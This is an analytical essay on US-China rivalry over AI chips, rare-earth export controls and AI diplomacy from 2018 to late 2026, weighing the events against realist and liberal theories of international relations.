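Huawei, a company in Shenzhen, makes telephone networks, smartphones and chips. In August 2018 Congress barred American government agencies from buying its equipment, and in December Canada arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. In May 2019 the Commerce Department stopped American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. A year later it extended the rule to foreign factories that used American tools, and so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, stopped supplying Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021.

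China retaliated carefully. It detained two Canadians days after Meng's arrest and freed them in September 2021, when she flew home. It did not act against Apple, although Apple made most of its phones in China. Realists would expect a weaker state to retaliate where it can bear the consequences.

Realists would be more surprised by Donald Trump's willingness to bargain. In 2018 his administration cut off supplies to the Chinese company ZTE and nearly put it out of business. Trump then had the ban lifted, complaining that too many people in China would lose their jobs. He also said he might intervene in the case of Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou if that helped him get a trade deal.

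### The chip controls of 2022 and what followed

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Sullivan's aim fits Mearsheimer's argument that great powers seek as much power over their rivals as they can get.

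Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designed slower versions for China, just within the limits. The department responded in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and began judging them by how much computing power they pack into a given area. It also required licences for sales to dozens of other countries, to stop resale. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the department restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

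China responded more strongly as it found materials that Americans could not easily buy elsewhere. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. A day after the American controls of December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds.

Offensive realists can read this sequence as each government using whatever advantage it had, while defensive realists can read it as a spiral in which every control led the other side to think it needed one too. The spiral explains the timing of China's measures well, but it doesn't explain China's drive for self-reliance, which is older than the controls. Beijing set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014 and an industrial plan with targets for domestic production a year later. The controls did give Chinese companies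 a reason to buy Chinese chips that they had thought inferior. By early 2026 the government was supporting at least four rivals to Nvidia, including Huawei, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*.

### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and disk drives. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. Within weeks, a magnet shortage had stopped work at some car factories, including a Ford plant in Chicago.

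The dispute escalated in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department introduced a rule that extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. China had evidently imitated the American rule on foreign factories that use American tools, as Waltz would have expected. Its new rule gave Beijing leverage over chip companies in third countries. Trump responded by threatening an extra tariff of 100 per cent.

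After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and China suspended its October measures for the same period. The two governments described the deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls. China kept the licensing system and paused parts of it.

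China has since extended the pause on its October rare-earth measures to 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce also ends. A separate pause on its ban on exporting gallium and the other materials lasts until 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that the general licensing rules remain, as does a ban on sales to the American armed forces.

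The Busan deal is the clearest case so far of the United States giving up a technology control under pressure. Offensive realists can account for this, since even the strongest state has to give way where its rival has more leverage. But the deal also supports the defensive realists' view that rivals can stop a spiral once both can see how it is harming them.

### Selling the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, and three months later it allowed them again. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher 2025) calls the second decision a quiet reversal. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed.

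Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions that the Commerce Department placed on H200 exports to China in January 2026. Each chip had to pass tests in the United States, which let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on the way, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) cites a congressional committee's figures, which show that by 11 May the department had approved 879,868 chips of this class, made by Nvidia and its competitor AMD, for companies with Chinese ties. The two companies had asked to sell 3.4 million. At 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips, the approved chips would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

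Far fewer chips reached China. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of such sales in the three months to late October, while about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

Offensive realism does not easily explain these approvals. A great power seeking the largest possible lead would not offer its only serious rival hundreds of thousands of AI training chips. The timing is also hard to explain with theories of rising and declining powers, because Washington loosened its rules just as AI progress was accelerating.

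### Lobbying, bargaining and dependence

Commercial lobbying explains a good deal of US policy on chip sales to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, pressed for months to regain access to a market that he thinks could reach $50 billion. Commerce Department officials helped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, pushed his staff to approve sales faster. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) found that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held up new curbs although Trump had approved them three times. This fits liberal theories, in which organised interests shape foreign policy.

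From a realist's point of view, the sums involved make the chip sales look worse. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts the $2.4 billion at about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, so a few hundred thousand chips matter much more to them than that revenue does to the United States.

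Bargaining over minerals is the better explanation for allowing H20 exports. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had included the chip in its deal with China over magnets. Bargaining is a less convincing explanation for the H200, because Trump approved that chip more than a month after the Busan truce, and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it. China did want looser controls, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists them among Xi's main requests in September. But it may have wanted the newest chips, and the machines to make its own, without wanting a large supply of older ones.

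Some officials also defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent. Huang argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". In 2025 Lutnick spoke more bluntly of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This is a realist argument too, since it aims to keep China in the kind of dependence that Waltz worried about.

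Whether the argument for selling chips to China works depends on timing. Suppose the United States sells China a million chips before 2030, and this delays mass production of equally good Chinese chips from 2030 to 2031. If Chinese factories would have made two million chips in that year, China has a million more chips before 2030 but a million fewer in the long run. The sale helps the United States if the competition lasts for decades, but it could be a serious mistake if the most important advances in AI come in the next three years.

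The argument also requires China to accept the dependence, and Beijing saw the risk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society describes a dispute inside the Chinese government. AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials would accept American chips only as a stopgap. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* adds that officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China admitted some H200s in August but let ByteDance and Tencent import only a small part of what they had licences for.

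If China buys American chips only until its own are ready, the delay in the example shrinks towards zero and the United States has simply sold its rival a million chips. China's response fits Waltz's theory well, because Beijing turned down chips its companies badly wanted in order to avoid relying on a rival. Lobbying seems to have been the main reason for the American decision, with the argument about dependence serving as a respectable justification.

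### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have also obtained computing power from sources that Washington never approved. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him attributing the leak to "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips.

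Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips found it easier to rent them in data centres abroad, which was apparently legal for a long time. ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who said in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese customers. Meta had about that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024.

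The Commerce Department acted against this on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power, anywhere in the world. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units on the department's scale. By Nvidia's published figures for the H200, that is about 760 chips. Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

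The rule had effects within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips, and that Samsung and TSMC paused some deliveries to Chinese customers. Samsung and TSMC now need American licences to make advanced chips that Chinese companies have designed.

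Offensive realists can count this as a return to the behavior their theory predicts, but domestic politics played a part too. The Commerce Department's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign of a split in the government. The announcement also came days after Huang resigned over reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is under investigation for possible smuggling. Nvidia, which has since reinstated Huang, says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips.

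In early December 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Way for a Chinese company to get computing power | American rule | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the newest American chips | Blocked | Some smuggling |
| Buy older chips such as the H200 | Licences case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff | Beijing admits few, and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rent American chips abroad | Licence needed above about 760 H200s or their equivalent | Companies are cancelling contracts |
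| Have its own designs made by Samsung or TSMC | Licence needed for advanced chips | Some deliveries have stopped |
| Buy Chinese chips | Controls on the machines and memory needed to make them | State support and growing sales |

The rules may change. Congress is considering two bipartisan bills that would tighten them, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says no more restrictions are needed. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump has suggested he might allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years. That would be the policy Sullivan rejected in 2022 of staying a couple of generations ahead.

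China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. Yet eight days after the rule appeared, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other materials. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing again only reserved the right to respond. China may be waiting for the truce to expire in January. For now it is acting more cautiously than in 2025, although it is probably no weaker.

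### Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November, when they agreed, according to both governments' accounts, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse an international document on military AI that included the same principle, so its agreement was a change. But the two leaders signed nothing and did not say what human control would involve. The promise also required little of them, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war.

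Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. It calls two new boards, one for trade and one for investment, the cornerstone of the agreement. The trade board deals only with goods that neither side considers sensitive. Both governments said they wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they used the phrase differently, as *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) shows. China's version included respect for Beijing's core interests, Taiwan above all, while the White House account left Taiwan out.

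AI came up around the summit. Anthropic had recently given a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Lee says that Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gave Beijing a reason to discuss rules on cyberattacks and crises. Beijing was responding to a rival's strength, and seems to have been less concerned about the loss of control over AI that worries advocates of a moratorium.

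### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first written agreement between the two governments specifically about AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American text, which set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry listed the same two items, so the two governments' accounts match on substance, unlike their accounts of the Busan deal.

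The two governments differ over the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. Mint reports that the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The label doesn't mean either government has accepted that AI far more capable than people is near.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using the agreement's channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and did no damage abroad, Beijing could decide that it had nothing to report.

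The two leaders differed more in their spoken remarks than in what they put in writing. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump rules out slowing down and plainly expresses a concern for relative gains: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

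The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on avoiding crises between their armed forces. Any realist would recommend one.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go beyond crisis management, because good tests help a developer make its AI safer and perhaps more useful.

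Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first standard would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second might allow thousands of them. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of moderate regulations for safety.

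None of this is in a written agreement. In China's account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention a promise about weapons. A promise that one side describes on television and the other leaves out of its record cannot bind either of them, even if the leaders did agree and Beijing preferred to keep it quiet. The Pentagon, meanwhile, is setting up a command for autonomous warfare.

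### China's plans for governing AI

China has made more formal international proposals on AI than the United States. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for people to stay in control of AI and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. In 2025 Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi told a summit in South Korea that the organization could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. It started work in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

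The Biden administration was willing to cooperate with China on AI governance to some extent. In 2024 China backed an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations, and the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use AI. The Trump administration is much more suspicious. Its 2025 action plan accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control.

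American officials have some reason to be suspicious of China's proposals, which would require China to give up very little. The proposals set no limit on military AI or on the size of training runs. China also uses them to object to countries withholding technology from one another, a complaint about chip controls. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety must not become a way of denying technology. All of this is consistent with Mearsheimer's view that powerful states write rules to suit themselves.

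The realist explanation fits American conduct just as well. A country that is ahead gains from avoiding constraints, while one that is behind gains from rules about sharing. If the two countries changed places, each would probably adopt some of the other's arguments. Liberals can fairly reply that an organisation China designed to serve its own interests may still be useful, for example by spreading methods of testing AI, and that the United States will have no say in it from outside.

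### Cooperation or crisis management?

These agreements count as cooperation, as Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) defines it, only if the governments changed what they would otherwise have done to suit one another. If each would have acted the same way anyway, their interests were in harmony.

By this standard, the nuclear promise of 2024 is mostly harmony. The truce over minerals is cooperation, because both governments set aside measures they had already announced and wanted to use. It is also the kind of cooperation realists accept most easily, since each government feared what the other could do. The AI dialogue has not yet required either government to change anything.

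The talks are therefore weak evidence for or against any of the four theories. Mearsheimer has for years recommended agreements on avoiding accidents, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, without becoming less hostile. The absence of binding limits is also weak evidence, because the dialogue is new and all four theories would expect such limits to be difficult to achieve. The evidence would be stronger if a government gave up something useful, for example by sharing a test that reveals how its own models fail or warning the other side about an accident it could have hidden.

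China's record with crisis lines gives some reason to doubt that the warnings would come. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, American officials spent hours trying to get their Chinese counterparts to answer the phone. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives. Six months later China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a sign of good relations and to withdraw from them when relations are bad, which is when Washington most wants them. A channel that one side declines to answer would be of little use in an AI incident, which could spread in hours.
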